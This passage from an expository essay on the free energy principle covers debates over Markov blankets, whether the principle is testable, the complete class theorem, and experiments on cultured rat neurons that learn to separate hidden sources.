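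In the heater example, the room and the yard are correlated because both retain the effects of the heater's past. They would be independent given the heater's entire history and the starting temperatures. The path formulation of the principle applies this remedy by defining the blanket over whole trajectories. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, calls this the proper way to define the boundary between a thing and everything else.

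This meets the objection that two parts of a system can be statistically dependent, given the blanket, even if neither acts directly on the other. If the inside and outside don't act on each other directly and their random disturbances are independent, their paths are independent given the path of the blanket. The proof needs neither a steady state nor a condition on solenoidal flow, which is an advantage for a theory of organisms, since they grow and die. Da Costa also describes a "sparse coupling conjecture", that in large enough nonlinear systems a blanket over paths implies one over momentary states. Mathematicians have proved only parts of it.

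The path formulation only partly answers the objection about noise. It describes the most probable path, the one a system would take if every random disturbance were zero. A planet stays close to such a path, but a single bacterium colliding with water molecules may not. The formulation also keeps the same definition of the belief, so the belief still matches the posterior by stipulation.

Under that stipulation the divergence is always zero and only the surprise falls. This reverses the usual picture of inference, in which the listener in the dark garden updated a belief after the rustle and the divergence fell while the surprise stayed at 1.609 nats. *The free energy principle made simpler* acknowledges the difference and asks whether calling this inference is just "teleological window-dressing". It answers that the most probable paths of the internal and active states are also the paths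 of a Bayesian filter, an algorithm that predicts the next state from the current motion and then corrects the prediction. The match holds over short periods, when disturbances are smooth and the flow is approximately linear. This is a better argument than relabelling surprise as free energy, because engineers do use such filters for inference. But two processes can follow the same path without both containing a model of what caused their input.

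### Statistical tool or physical edge

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 to simplify reasoning in networks of probabilities. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts his example of a burglar alarm. Movement in a house, caused by a burglar or a neighbour's cat, can set off the alarm, and so can a power surge. The blanket of "movement" consists of its direct causes (the burglar and the cat), its direct effect (the alarm) and the other cause of that effect (the surge). Someone who knows about all four learns nothing more about movement when a neighbour phones to report the alarm. This blanket helps with calculation and is not a physical boundary in the house.

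In *Life as we know it* (2013), Friston used the same construction to find a thing's boundary. He simulated particles in a fluid and prevented a third of them from exerting electrochemical forces on the others. He recorded which particles affected which, took the eight most densely connected as the internal states, and used Pearl's rule to find their blanket. On a plot, the blanket surrounds the internal particles like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues object that the blanket was bound to lie close to the internal particles because the particles interact only at short range. The network also leaves out the simulation's Newtonian forces, and a different threshold for what counts as a connection would have produced a different network.

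Their knee-jerk example shows how the construction can go wrong. A doctor's hammer and the patient's own motor command can both activate the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. If the command is an internal state, Pearl's rule puts the hammer in the patient's blanket, because the hammer is another cause of the same effect. A finer model, with the tendon and its sensory nerve between the hammer and the neurons, would leave the hammer outside. But a modeller can always add a closer cause, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse, so the blanket's position depends on how the modeller describes the system.

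Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of research. In "inference with a model", an organism uses a model of its environment, and any Markov blanket is a formal device in that model. In "inference within a model", a scientist models the organism and its environment together and looks for the boundary between them. Only inference within a model could show where an agent ends, and it needs philosophical premises that the mathematics doesn't supply.

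Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that there is only one kind of blanket, which has different properties in different settings, just as the number 1 has a next number among the whole numbers but not among the real numbers. Ramstead also treats scientific models as useful fictions. On that view, there is no robust difference between the two kinds of research, and the boundary is simply part of a good model of the organism.

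Treating the Markov blanket as a useful fiction answers the charge of mistaking a model for a thing, but a fiction can't decide whether a notebook is part of its owner's mind, which is the sort of question philosophers hoped the blanket would settle. Ramstead and others, however, described their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems as "ontological" in a 2019 paper that Bruineberg and colleagues quote. The article by Bruineberg and colleagues drew 35 commentaries, and their response, *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), ends by criticising the indiscriminate use of both Markov blankets and the free energy principle.

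Sánchez-Cañizares (2021), in *The Free Energy Principle*, makes a similar point about "Markovian monism", a philosophical reading of the principle in which the same internal states can be described both physically and as beliefs. This reading assumes a division between system and environment, then uses the two descriptions to explain how the system can know its environment. Sánchez-Cañizares thinks this circularity is harmless in a scientific theory, which may start from assumptions it doesn't justify, but not in a philosophy that claims to explain the foundations.

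### What "as if" claims

The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff argues in *The Idealized Mind* (2025) that brains have generative models and perform inference only under an idealised description. Friston replies in *The Physics of ‘As If’* that the free energy principle does not idealise brains the way a physicist idealises cows by treating them as spheres in a vacuum. He says astronomers can describe the moon's motion exactly by treating it as a sphere with a position and a velocity, and its craters matter only to someone who wants to land there. In the same way, he argues, the activity of whole populations of neurons would be exactly equivalent to inference under a generative model.

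The comparison with the moon is less favourable than it looks. Astronomers can check the orbit of an ideal sphere against the moon's real orbit, which differs slightly because the moon's mass is unevenly distributed. The equivalence between neural activity and inference is exact for systems that meet its conditions, but whether populations of neurons meet them at any scale is an empirical question, and the results of Aguilera and colleagues are a reason for doubt.

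We may learn little about minds even from an exact description. The description of the hut also fits the weather, since the mathematics lets us swap the labels and say that the outside air infers the room's temperature. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) largely accept this. They present the principle as a map of whatever itself behaves like a map, and add that most things do so at some level of description. They also say that, on one reading, any two coupled things model each other in a "very trivial sense".

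Some conditions might narrow the range of systems the principle covers. *The free energy principle made simpler* limits the argument to systems with more internal and active states than sensory ones. That excludes a hut described by one temperature per layer, but not the same hut described in more detail, with several thermometers indoors. Da Costa adds that when a system's own motion has almost no randomness, its most probable path minimises expected free energy, which makes it look like a planner. But low randomness alone can't identify planners, because a thrown stone has it too.

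A more telling difference is that the hut's belief about the weather can't be wrong, because it is defined as the true posterior. People misjudge sizes and distances, hear cats that aren't there and draw different conclusions from the same evidence when it comes in a different order. To describe such errors, a modeller needs a generative model that differs from the actual statistics of the world, or a restricted variational family, and neither follows from the fact that a person persists.

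*The free energy principle made simpler* compares the principle to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball. On this view, there is a specific, refutable theory only once someone commits to a particular generative model. For the listener in the garden, that means stating which animals might be there, what each of them sounds like and which neurons represent the probabilities, none of which follows from the argument from persistence.

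## Is the principle testable, and does it add anything to Bayesian inference?

An experiment can contradict a particular generative model, but that leaves open whether any observation could contradict the free energy principle itself, and whether the principle predicts anything that Bayesian inference does not. These two questions are independent. A theory that merely renamed gravity would be easy to test but would add nothing, and a theorem can contribute a great deal to science even though no experiment could refute it.

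### What each assumption adds

Gershman starts from the case with the fewest assumptions, an observer who takes no action and can hold any belief. Minimising free energy, applying Bayes' rule and drawing unlimited samples then all lead to the same posterior, so the free energy principle makes no predictions of its own in this case. If the observer hears the rustle in the garden and gives the cat a probability of 0.6, that supports all three accounts equally, and a probability of 0.8 counts equally against them.

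Distinctive predictions appear when a modeller restricts the belief, says how neurons do the minimising, or brings in action.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference with unrestricted beliefs | One prior and one likelihood explain a person's answers in several tasks, and the order of the evidence doesn't matter when the rules stay the same | Answers that no single prior and likelihood could produce |
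| Free energy minimisation with a restricted belief | Systematic errors, such as overconfidence, where causes depend strongly on one another | Accurate beliefs about such causes, or errors that vary at random from trial to trial |
| Predictive coding | Some neurons signal the difference between input and prediction and pass it up a hierarchy | No such signals where the model places them |
| Active inference | People give up some reward for information they can't use | People seek information only when it could improve a later choice |

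Evidence for one of these claims needn't support the others. For example, finding neurons that signal prediction errors wouldn't show that perception is Bayesian, because the brain might still give those errors the wrong weights.

For action, Gershman compares expected free energy with the older idea that people choose the observation they expect to learn most from. In the version Gershman analyses, the agent has no separate preferences. Expected free energy is then the entropy of the predicted outcomes minus the expected information gain, and lower is better. Suppose the listener considers the cat and the wind equally probable and can shine a torch that would reveal the cause, check a camera that is right 80% of the time, or look at a blank wall.

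| Action | Entropy of the outcome | Expected information gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torch | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Camera | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.500 |
| Wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who wants to learn as much as possible prefers the torch to the camera and the camera to the wall, whereas someone who minimises the score ranks the torch and the wall equally and the camera last. Gershman identifies this aversion to unpredictable outcomes as a real difference between the two theories, and adds that they coincide when the action alone determines the outcome. But the agent then learns nothing, because it can predict every outcome with certainty. Every action has a score and an information gain of zero, so the theories agree only because neither favours any action.

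The usual score, G, includes preferences. If the agent prefers all outcomes equally, G ranks the three actions exactly as information gain does. So whether active inference departs from the older idea depends on which score the modeller chooses.

### Is unification worth having?

Gershman anticipates the reply that a unifying theory is meant to bring claims together, so it makes no sense to look for what is unique to it. This reply has some force, because Bayes' rule gives the right answer but no method for reaching it, whereas a modeller who chooses a generative model and a variational family can derive an update rule from free energy. Vafaii and colleagues derived their spiking network this way, and Bayes' rule alone would not have led them to it.

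Gershman argues that when a unified model fails, researchers need to know which part is wrong. Suppose a model combines mean-field beliefs, Gaussian distributions and gradient descent, and it predicts that people will be overconfident about the size of distant objects. If they aren't, the error could lie in any of these three assumptions or in the generative model. Only an experiment that varies them separately can show which. A correct prediction is also hard to interpret, because it might result entirely from the generative model rather than from the way the system minimises free energy.

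Free energy can be minimised in small steps, by direct calculation or with a learned mapping, so it doesn't single out an algorithm. The derivations come from variational inference, which is older than the principle. The principle adds the suggestion that one objective is worth trying everywhere, from vision to movement. This is a good way to produce hypotheses, but it isn't evidence for any of them.

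### Can anyone refute a principle?

Many defenders agree that no experiment could refute the principle. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares it to calculus, because researchers use it to write down generative models, which they then test. On this view, the principle is a piece of mathematics, while predictive coding is a process theory that could be false.

Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, develops this defence with a case from biology. In 1910 Alfred Lotka proposed equations for chemical reactions that catalyse themselves. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equations of the same form to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had multiplied and their prey had declined when fishing nearly stopped during the First World War, and why the prey recovered when fishing resumed. The equations make a claim about chemicals, fish or anything else in the world only when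 a scientist says what the symbols stand for.

Andrews calls the equations the structure of a model and the scientist's interpretation its construal, and proposes that "free energy principle" should refer only to the structure. Demanding that the principle be falsifiable would then be a category error. Andrews accepts the critics' worry that the principle is empty but denies that this is a fault, since nobody asks for evidence for Conway's Game of Life, a set of rules for a simulation on a grid. The distinction also explains how one "theory" can appear to support both the view that the mind is confined to the brain and the view that it extends beyond it, because different writers have added different construals.

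If the principle is an empty structure, as this defence holds, it can't explain anything, and Andrews criticises a 2018 paper by Ramstead and colleagues for stating that it explains, from first principles, how living things resist decay. Andrews also objects that Gershman's critique concerns process models rather than the principle. But Andrews concludes that researchers must judge each model separately, which is what Gershman set out to do, so they disagree mostly about what the name "free energy principle" covers.

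Another defence treats the principle as an analysis of what it means for a self-organising system to exist. The reasons for believing it would then be conceptual and mathematical, and it could be used to rule out process theories in which an organism needs an outside teacher to tell it the right answers. This would leave many theories standing, because many learning methods need no teacher and were invented without any mention of the principle. Even if no experiment bears on the analysis, it can still be criticised for implying that a room in a stone hut infers the weather.

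### The comparison with least action

Defenders often compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics. The action of a path is kinetic energy minus potential energy, added up over time, and in simple cases an object takes the path with the smallest action. Suppose a 1-kilogram ball leaves the ground and lands two seconds later, with gravity rounded to 10 metres per second squared. A parabolic path that peaks at 4 metres has an action of −32 joule-seconds, as does one that peaks at 6 metres. The ball takes the path that peaks at 5 metres, which has an action of −33.3 joule-seconds.

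No experiment could refute the bare claim that the ball minimises something, because any path it took would minimise the squared distance from that same path. The claim has physical content only when it specifies the quantity. Physicists use kinetic minus potential energy, a short formula that they can write down before anyone throws the ball and that also works for pendulums and planets.

The free energy principle does not supply a formula like the physicist's. For the hut, the surprise of each combination of temperatures came from the equations for how the temperatures change, which already predict everything the hut does. A generative model that a researcher writes down in advance is closer to the physicist's formula, but a successful prediction is then evidence for that model rather than for the principle.

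Physicists also value the principle of least action for its results. It carries over to quantum mechanics, and Emmy Noether used it to prove that every continuous symmetry of the laws of physics has a matching conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum. The free energy principle is much younger, and its main results so far are process theories such as active inference. If experiments supported these theories, the principle would deserve some credit for leading to them.

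Finally, least action covers essentially all known fundamental laws of physics, whereas the free energy principle covers only systems that meet its conditions. The notes page *Free energy principle*, citing the book *Models of the Mind*, reports a similar remark by Friston that there is little to do with the principle except ask whether measurable systems conform to it. The answer could be yes or no. The versions that require a steady state can hold only approximately for an animal, so researchers need to know how quickly the conclusions fail as a system departs from the conditions. If brains turned out to depart too far, the mathematics would still be correct but would not apply to them.

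### A tautology, useful or not

Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, starts from the same concession as the principle's defenders but draws the opposite conclusion. Byrnes finds it plausible that the cortex approximates Bayesian inference, a substantive claim that could be false, but objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain, including the brainstem circuit that regulates the heart. If the principle is a tautology, anything that follows from it also follows from the premises that prove it, so nobody has to mention it.

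Noether's theorem is a tautology in the same sense, but physicists who tried to do without it would end up proving it again, for example when explaining why an isolated molecule keeps its angular momentum. Other theorems are trivia that never come up unless someone mentions them. Byrnes considers the free energy principle trivia because he has found no claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to discuss with the principle than without it.

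In the language of active inference, a thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and the heater fulfils the prediction. Byrnes asks what happens if two thermostats control one heater through an AND gate or an OR gate. If one is set to 18 degrees and the other to 21, an engineer can see at once that the room stays near 18 with an AND gate, because the heater runs only when both thermostats call for heat, and near 21 with an OR gate, because either thermostat can turn the heater on. Someone who starts by asking what temperature the combined system "predicts" has to work out the engineer's answer first.

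*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) makes three main points. First, control theory suits systems that engineers design, but it gives a less complete picture of brains and artificial neural networks, which develop by growth or training. Second, a general framework is useful for discussing agents whose workings nobody knows yet. Third, active inference is more general than reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, because it includes one form of reinforcement learning as a special case. These points support having some general theory of agents, but a general theory can still be false, and none of the three is the kind of example that Byrnes asked for. The reply offers one candidate, an experiment in which cultured neurons played a video game, but accepts that researchers could interpret the result in other terms.

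The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Byrnes objects to sentences such as "in order to minimise free energy, the agent learns a model of its environment". The principle would also apply to a simple organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings and had no use for learning. Deriving learning from the principle is therefore like saying that stars burn hydrogen because of Hamiltonian mechanics, a general formulation of the laws of motion that also applies to cold rocks. The reply to Byrnes makes a similar concession about planning. It treats active inference as a theory inspired by the principle, without claiming to derive it, and calls the usual step from the principle to active inference unconvincing.

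They disagree more about whether to treat perception and action together. Byrnes argues that one algorithm can't handle both, because the senses supply the right answer after a wrong prediction, but nothing reveals which action would have been better after a bad one. This holds for a traveller choosing between an inn and a mountain hut, who never learns what the other night would have been like. It is less convincing for reflexes, where the difference between a hand's predicted and actual position shows which way to move. The reply is that two coupled algorithms can still be worth studying as one system. Both could be right, since perception and action could share an objective but use different algorithms.

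### Separating the charges from the rhetoric

The accusation of evasion is more serious than that of tautology because it also applies to the process theories. In *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, Mangalam (2025) argues that defenders of Bayesian theories respond to a failed prediction by adjusting the priors, saying that the brain only approximates Bayes' rule or merely behaves as if it followed the rule, or moving the claim to another level of description. For example, when recordings from single neurons in monkeys did not show an effect that predictive coding seemed to require, some defenders suggested that it might appear at other scales or in other tasks.

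Each of these responses can be legitimate if the change leads to a new prediction. For example, a mean-field learner makes errors that an exact Bayesian wouldn't. Unlike merely calling the observer "suboptimal", the mean-field explanation predicts larger errors where the causes are more strongly correlated, and no errors where they are independent.

Mangalam also argues that evidence contradicts the Bayesian brain hypothesis, citing stable biases in human judgement and neural activity with "heavy tails", in which extreme values are more common than a Gaussian allows. A claim can't be both immune to evidence and contradicted by it, so the two charges must apply to different claims. The heavy tails don't conflict with Bayes' rule, which also applies to non-Gaussian beliefs such as the two-peaked one about the crash in the garden. They might be evidence against the Gaussian assumption in predictive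 coding, but only indirectly, because those Gaussians describe the causes of sensation and the brain's beliefs about them, not the fluctuations of neurons.

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks measured how precisely people judged height by sight alone and by touch alone, and used those measurements to predict their judgements with both senses together, a prediction that could have failed. Mangalam cites this study as a case in which modellers fitted the ingredients of their model to the behaviour they were explaining, but it is evidence against that charge.

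The 2025 preprint *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* is harsher, and Mangalam says that its sharp tone is deliberate. It calls the principle an "epistemological sinkhole" and demands its immediate retirement. It argues that active inference is ordinary feedback control under a new name, which is close to Byrnes's point about thermostats. It also argues that the principle has not led to a single novel, testable prediction about the brain or behaviour that wasn't fitted afterwards. The principle's defenders accept that it makes no such predictions on its own. But the criticism is too sweeping when applied to the process theories, since anyone can work out in advance how overconfident a mean-field observer should be about two correlated causes.

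Enthusiasts have exaggerated too. In 2022 Ramstead and colleagues called the principle "uniquely, the ideal model of generic systems in statistical physics". Ramstead has since become more guarded. In the abstract for a September 2026 lecture (University of Twente, *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture*, 2026), Ramstead lists the roles that people have given the principle, including an empirical principle, a mathematical theory of every "thing", a metaphysics of mind and a theory of consciousness. Ramstead remarks that it is hard to see how it could be all of these at once, and says that in some respects it has yet to live up to the hype.

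### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, explains why it is so easy to describe behaviour as Bayesian. It concerns rules for acting on observations. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. If there are finitely many possible states and available rules, and a person may also choose between rules at random, then every admissible rule is the best possible one for some prior.

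Suppose the listener in the garden can go out to chase the cat away. Staying in when there is a cat and going out when there is only wind each have a loss of 1. A rustle still has a probability of 0.6 if there is a cat and 0.1 if there is only wind.

| Rule | Average loss if there is a cat | Average loss if there is only wind | Prior probability of a cat for which the rule is best |
|---|---|---|---|
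| Never go out | 1 | 0 | Up to 0.14 |
| Go out after a rustle | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.14 to 0.69 |
| Always go out | 0 | 1 | 0.69 or more |
| Go out only after silence | 0.6 | 0.9 | None |

Going out only after silence is inadmissible, because going out only after a rustle does better in both states. Each of the other three rules is optimal for some prior. An observer who sees the listener go out after a rustle can fit a prior of 0.3 and correctly call the behaviour Bayes-optimal, but this shows little more than that the listener isn't wasting information.

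The losses are usually unknown as well. If missing a cat has a loss of 10, always going out is optimal for any prior above 0.18. Someone who always goes out may therefore believe cats are common, or may just hate to miss one. Even the inadmissible rule becomes reasonable if the modeller can change the likelihoods, for example by supposing that the listener thinks a garden goes quiet when a cat arrives.

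Andrews notes that proponents rely on this theorem when they say that any system the principle covers has a generative model. That claim follows from choosing to describe the system this way, so it isn't a finding about anything an experimenter could measure in an animal. It also holds only under the theorem's conditions. For example, a listener who tosses a coin to decide whether to go out has an average loss of 0.5 in either state. Going out only after a rustle has a lower average loss in both states, so no prior makes the coin optimal with these losses and likelihoods.

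As with judgements of probability, a second task limits the modeller's freedom. Suppose someone never goes out when the two losses are equal, which requires a prior of 0.14 or less, but always goes out when missing a cat has a loss of 10, which requires a prior of at least 0.18. No single prior fits both choices, so the person isn't making Bayesian choices under these losses and likelihoods.

### Saying in advance what would count against a claim

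Mangalam lists seven findings that would count against Bayesian theories of the brain. The table shows which claim each of them threatens.

| Finding | Claim at risk |
|---|---|
| Supposed error neurons respond in the same way whether or not a stimulus violates expectations | Predictive coding |
| Experimentally induced expectations change neither neural activity nor behaviour | Influence of priors on perception |
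| Disturbing higher brain areas doesn't change error responses in lower ones | The hierarchy in predictive coding |
| Changing the uncertainty doesn't change neural gain or connectivity | Precision weighting |
| People persistently depart from the optimum when the experimenter sets the priors and likelihoods | Optimal Bayesian behaviour |
| No neurons behave as a proposed code for probabilities requires | That particular code |
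| Models of psychiatric disorders fail to predict symptoms or the effects of treatment in new patients | Those clinical models |

None of these findings would refute the free energy principle itself, which is consistent with what its defenders say. The list is most useful for the narrower claims, but its criterion about optimal behaviour is easy to get around. Mangalam counts only departures that noise, heuristics and approximation can't explain, and someone who can choose the approximation after seeing the results can explain many of them.

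Samara (2026), in *Predict this*, addresses this kind of loophole by asking researchers to commit themselves before they see the data. The proposal applies to studies that explain their results by predictive processing in words, without a full mathematical model. Such a study should specify:

- what the brain predicts, and over what timescale
- which measurement stands for prediction error, and whether it should rise or fall
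- which kind of uncertainty or precision matters, and how the researchers manipulate or measure it
- how the error shrinks, for example through a change of belief, learning or action
- at least one result that would favour a rival explanation

Samara considers the last item the most important because it identifies an observation that could count against the proposed account. A study by Tabas and von Kriegstein (2024) meets all five conditions. They gave listeners two sources of expectation about the next sound, repetition and instructions, and specified beforehand what brain responses should look like if errors reflected one source, the other or both. The responses fitted a combination of the two.

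Samara's main example is anxiety. On one account, anxious people have an overly precise prior that their body is under threat, so signals of calm hardly change it. On the other, bodily signals have too little precision, so prediction errors have little influence. Both accounts use the same vocabulary, and a difference between anxious and calm people in a heartbeat task could seem to support either.

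To see why, suppose two people expect a heart rate of 100 beats a minute while the signals from their bodies indicate 70. One has a rigid prior and the other has a weak signal. Each person's estimate is the average of the expected and signalled rates, weighted by their precisions, which are in arbitrary units.

| | Rigid prior | Weak signal |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the prior | 9 | 1 |
| Precision of the bodily signal | 1 | 0.11 |
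| Estimated heart rate | 97 | 97 |
| Estimate with a pulse monitor that shows 70, with a precision of 1 | 94.5 | 84.2 |

The estimates are identical at first because they depend only on the ratio of the two precisions. As Samara predicts, a better signal separates the two people, because it has much more effect on the person whose own signal is weak. A change in expectations doesn't separate them in this simple model, although Samara expects it to have a stronger effect on the person with the rigid prior. If both people came to expect 90 beats instead of 100, with the same confidence as before, both estimates would fall by 9. A verbal commitment can therefore seem to separate two accounts when it doesn't, which is a reason to work out the numbers first. Samara accepts that formal models are stronger when researchers can build them.

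Explanations of other disorders have the same problem. *Predictive coding in psychopathology* (Alotaibi, 2026) reports that some models trace psychosis to overly precise sensory prediction errors and others to weak or unreliable priors at higher levels. For autism, researchers disagree about whether priors are weak or merely slow to change.

Even a formal model can't be refuted if researchers refit it to every new result. Samara takes this concern from Bowman and colleagues' *Is predictive coding falsifiable?* (2023). Refitting shows that the model can describe the results, but it doesn't test one hypothesis across them. The evidence is stronger when a model keeps the same structure and settings across tasks and predicts better than its rivals. For anxiety, researchers could estimate each person's precisions from one task and use them, unchanged, to predict the effect of a pulse monitor.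 They would then compare the result with a different explanation, that anxious people pay more attention to signs of threat. This explanation predicts biased responses even when the precision of bodily signals stays the same.

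## What experiments have found

The most direct test of free energy minimisation in living tissue uses rat neurons in a dish. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) fitted a model to the first tenth of each recording and used it, without refitting, to predict the rest. Experiments on whole brains mostly address narrower claims, such as whether animals use priors as Bayes' rule prescribes and whether neurons signal prediction errors.

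### Separating two hidden sources

Researchers grew about half a million cortical cells from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes in its floor. Within about ten days the neurons had formed an active network. A computer then switched two hidden sources on or off at random every second and turned them into pulses at 32 of the electrodes. Half of these electrodes copied source 1 with a probability of 75% and source 2 with a probability of 25%, and the other half did the reverse. Each session had 256 of these patterns and about four minutes of rest, and an experiment ran for 100 sessions, or about 14 hours. A network that responds to the sources themselves, and not just to nearby pulses, has solved a small version of the cocktail party problem, in which a guest follows one voice among several.

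Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo (2015), in *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, introduced this design with 23 trained cultures and 37 controls. They counted spikes between 10 and 30 milliseconds after each pulse, because most spikes that a pulse triggers directly come earlier. Over the sessions, neurons near many of the electrodes came to favour one source. But a neuron that merely followed one nearby electrode would also favour a source, responding three times as often to source 1 alone as to source 2 alone, because its electrode copies the two sources in a ratio of 75 to 25. A ratio above three suggests that the neuron combines several inputs. Of the 716 electrodes that favoured a source, 94 (13%) had a ratio above three, and their number grew during training. The team also calculated free energy as energy minus entropy, assuming that firing rates encode beliefs about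 the sources, and found that it fell.

*In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) compared 23 cultures with an ideal Bayesian observer that received the same pulses. The researchers summarised each culture by the electrodes most selective for each source, and adjusted the observer to learn at the same pace. In both of these studies, the researchers chose the generative model themselves, whereas the 2023 study tried to work it out from the neurons' responses.

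### From a neuron's response to a free energy

Isomura and colleagues averaged the electrodes that favoured each source, which gave two response levels between 0 and 1, and modelled each level as a single unit. The unit's activity, x, changes according to

change in x ∝ −ln [x / (1 − x)] + Wo + h,

where o lists the 32 inputs, W their connection strengths and h a threshold. The activity settles at an S-shaped function of the total drive, Wo + h. Integrating the right-hand side over x and reversing the sign gives a cost function that the unit descends:

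L = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) − x(Wo + h) + constant.

For a belief q that a single source is on, the free energy is

F = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) − q ln [p(o, on) / p(o, off)] − ln p(o, off).

The two formulas have the same form if x is the belief and the total drive is the logarithm of the odds that the source is on. For the rustle in the garden, the log odds of a cat are ln (0.12/0.08), or 0.405, and a unit with that drive settles at 0.6, the posterior probability of a cat.

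Under the same matching, the threshold corresponds to the prior, which the team set from the average response in the first ten sessions. The connection strengths correspond to the likelihoods the network has learned. Under a learning rule that lowers the same cost function, each strength comes to reflect how often an electrode was delivering a pulse when the unit was active. An ideal learner would estimate this likelihood as 0.875 for source 1 and an electrode in the first group, because the electrode copies source 1 on 75% of occasions and source 2, which is on half the time, on the other 25%. For an electrode in the second group, the estimate would be 0.625.

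The team started from the strengths in the first ten sessions, calculated the unit's response to each pattern, and used those responses to update the strengths. They repeated these steps up to session 100 without using any later recordings. In 30 experiments on 21 cultures, the forecast strengths differed from those calculated from the actual recordings by less than 4%, measured as squared error relative to squared size. The team also reports that the model predicted more than 80% of the responses in session 100. Free energy fell over the sessions, and it fell faster in four experiments where each group of electrodes copied only one source.

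### How much of the result is built in?

The first step would work for almost any neuron. A unit whose activity settles at an S-shaped function of its input always has a cost function of this form, so a modeller can interpret its activity as a belief. Isomura and colleagues accept that such a mapping is not enough to validate the principle. Their evidence is the forecast, which could have failed if the connections had changed in a way that did not lower the same function.

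The forecast tests the connections only indirectly, because the team did not measure their strengths. It calculated the "observed" strengths from the recorded responses using the model's own learning rule. The predicted and observed strengths therefore both depend on that rule, and if real synapses followed a different one, the comparison would reveal it only if the responses also differed from the forecast. The fall in free energy adds little to the finding that the neurons became more selective, because once the strengths have their best values for a session's responses, free energy depends mainly on how well those responses sort the input patterns.

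The 4% error is also hard to interpret without a baseline. One baseline is the error, on the same scale, from guessing that every likelihood is 0.5, as if the network had learned nothing. That error depends on how sharply the real responses distinguish between the source being on and off.

| Average response with the source on | Average response with it off | Error of the "learned nothing" guess |
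|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 7% |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 2% |

An error below 4% is impressive for neurons like those in the first row but unremarkable for those in the last. Isomura and colleagues also found a strong correlation between the forecast and calculated strengths at session 100. A guess of 0.5 everywhere could not produce that correlation, but a forecast that kept the strengths at their session 10 values might. Because the computer repeated the same sequence of 256 patterns in every session, a forecast of no further change would also have matched some of the later responses.

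A comparison with other learning rules would show how much the free energy account adds, but the main text of the 2023 paper doesn't fit any other rules to the cultures. Instead, it draws on earlier theoretical work to argue that simple Hebbian rules amount to Bayesian learning with a biased prior and can't separate the sources. The successful rule is also Hebbian, with an extra term that keeps the connection strengths within bounds, and could be proposed without any knowledge of free energy. The free energy account narrows the choice of rules by requiring that one function govern both the responses and the learning.

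Only seven of the control recordings were new. The rest came from the 2015 study, so the experimenters already knew that those cultures had become selective, although the forecast used only the first ten sessions of each recording.

#### Drugs as changed priors

If the threshold encodes the prior, changing how easily the neurons fire should change the network's prior. Isomura and colleagues added bicuculline, which blocks inhibition, to six cultures, and diazepam, which strengthens it, to seven. In the new recordings, the average response was 3.0 spikes per trial without drugs, 3.7 with bicuculline and 2.3 with diazepam. Both drugs reduced the selectivity that the neurons developed. Similarly, a simulated observer learned the sources when its prior matched their true frequency of 0.5, but learned them poorly when its prior was 0.2 or 0.8.

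This result only weakly distinguishes the free energy account from others, because any theory in which learning depends on neural activity predicts that raising or lowering the activity will disturb learning. A more unusual prediction of the free energy account is that if bicuculline makes a culture "expect" each source to be on 80% of the time, the culture should learn better when the sources really are on 80% of the time. A rival account in which the drug simply makes neurons fire too much would predict that more frequent pulses make learning worse.

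The work supports the claim that the activity and learning of cultured neurons lower the same free energy under one generative model. It has little bearing on predictive coding, because the model has a single layer and no error units, and it does not test the free energy principle itself.

#### New cultures, same model

In *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025) ran 27 new experiments on 12 cultures. They used the same two-source design but a much finer array of 26,400 electrodes, and could record from up to 1,024 of them at once. The responses to the two sources again became more distinct, and free energy again fell.

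They also separated free energy into its two terms, the KL penalty and accuracy. Both rose during learning, but accuracy rose more. A learner in the garden would show the same pattern. Someone who doesn't know which sounds cats make keeps the prior after every rustle, so the penalty is zero. As they learn the sounds, their beliefs move further from the prior and explain the sounds better.

This strengthens the finding that cultures learn to separate the sources. It adds less support for the free energy principle, because Mayama and colleagues calculated free energy from each session's responses with the same model and did not base their analysis on a forecast. Some of their other results may also follow partly from how the model is defined. The KL penalty rose and fell with the spread of the responses (average correlation 0.78), but in this model the response is the belief, so more varied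 responses almost automatically mean larger departures from the prior.

The team was mainly interested in integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts constrain one another as a whole. A rough measure inspired by that theory rose early in training and later declined. It correlated strongly with the KL penalty (0.89 on average) and only loosely with free energy (0.36), with large differences between experiments. Mayama and colleagues stress that this does not directly show whether a dish of neurons is conscious.

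Yaron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, point out that cultures lack the brain's native architecture and structured sensory input. Their spontaneous activity also differs from the brain's, with bursts across the whole network that may result from receiving so little input. Experiments on cultures can't show whether a cortex passes predictions down and errors up, though they can show that neurons learn about hidden causes without the layers and areas of a cortex.

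### Do expected sights evoke smaller responses?

If higher brain areas subtract their predictions from the signals of lower areas, as predictive coding claims, a stimulus that a person expects should leave less error and evoke a smaller response. Suppose a higher area predicts a blend of two patterns, weighted by their probabilities of 90% and 10%. The remaining error is then nine times as large when the less likely pattern appears as when the more likely one does.

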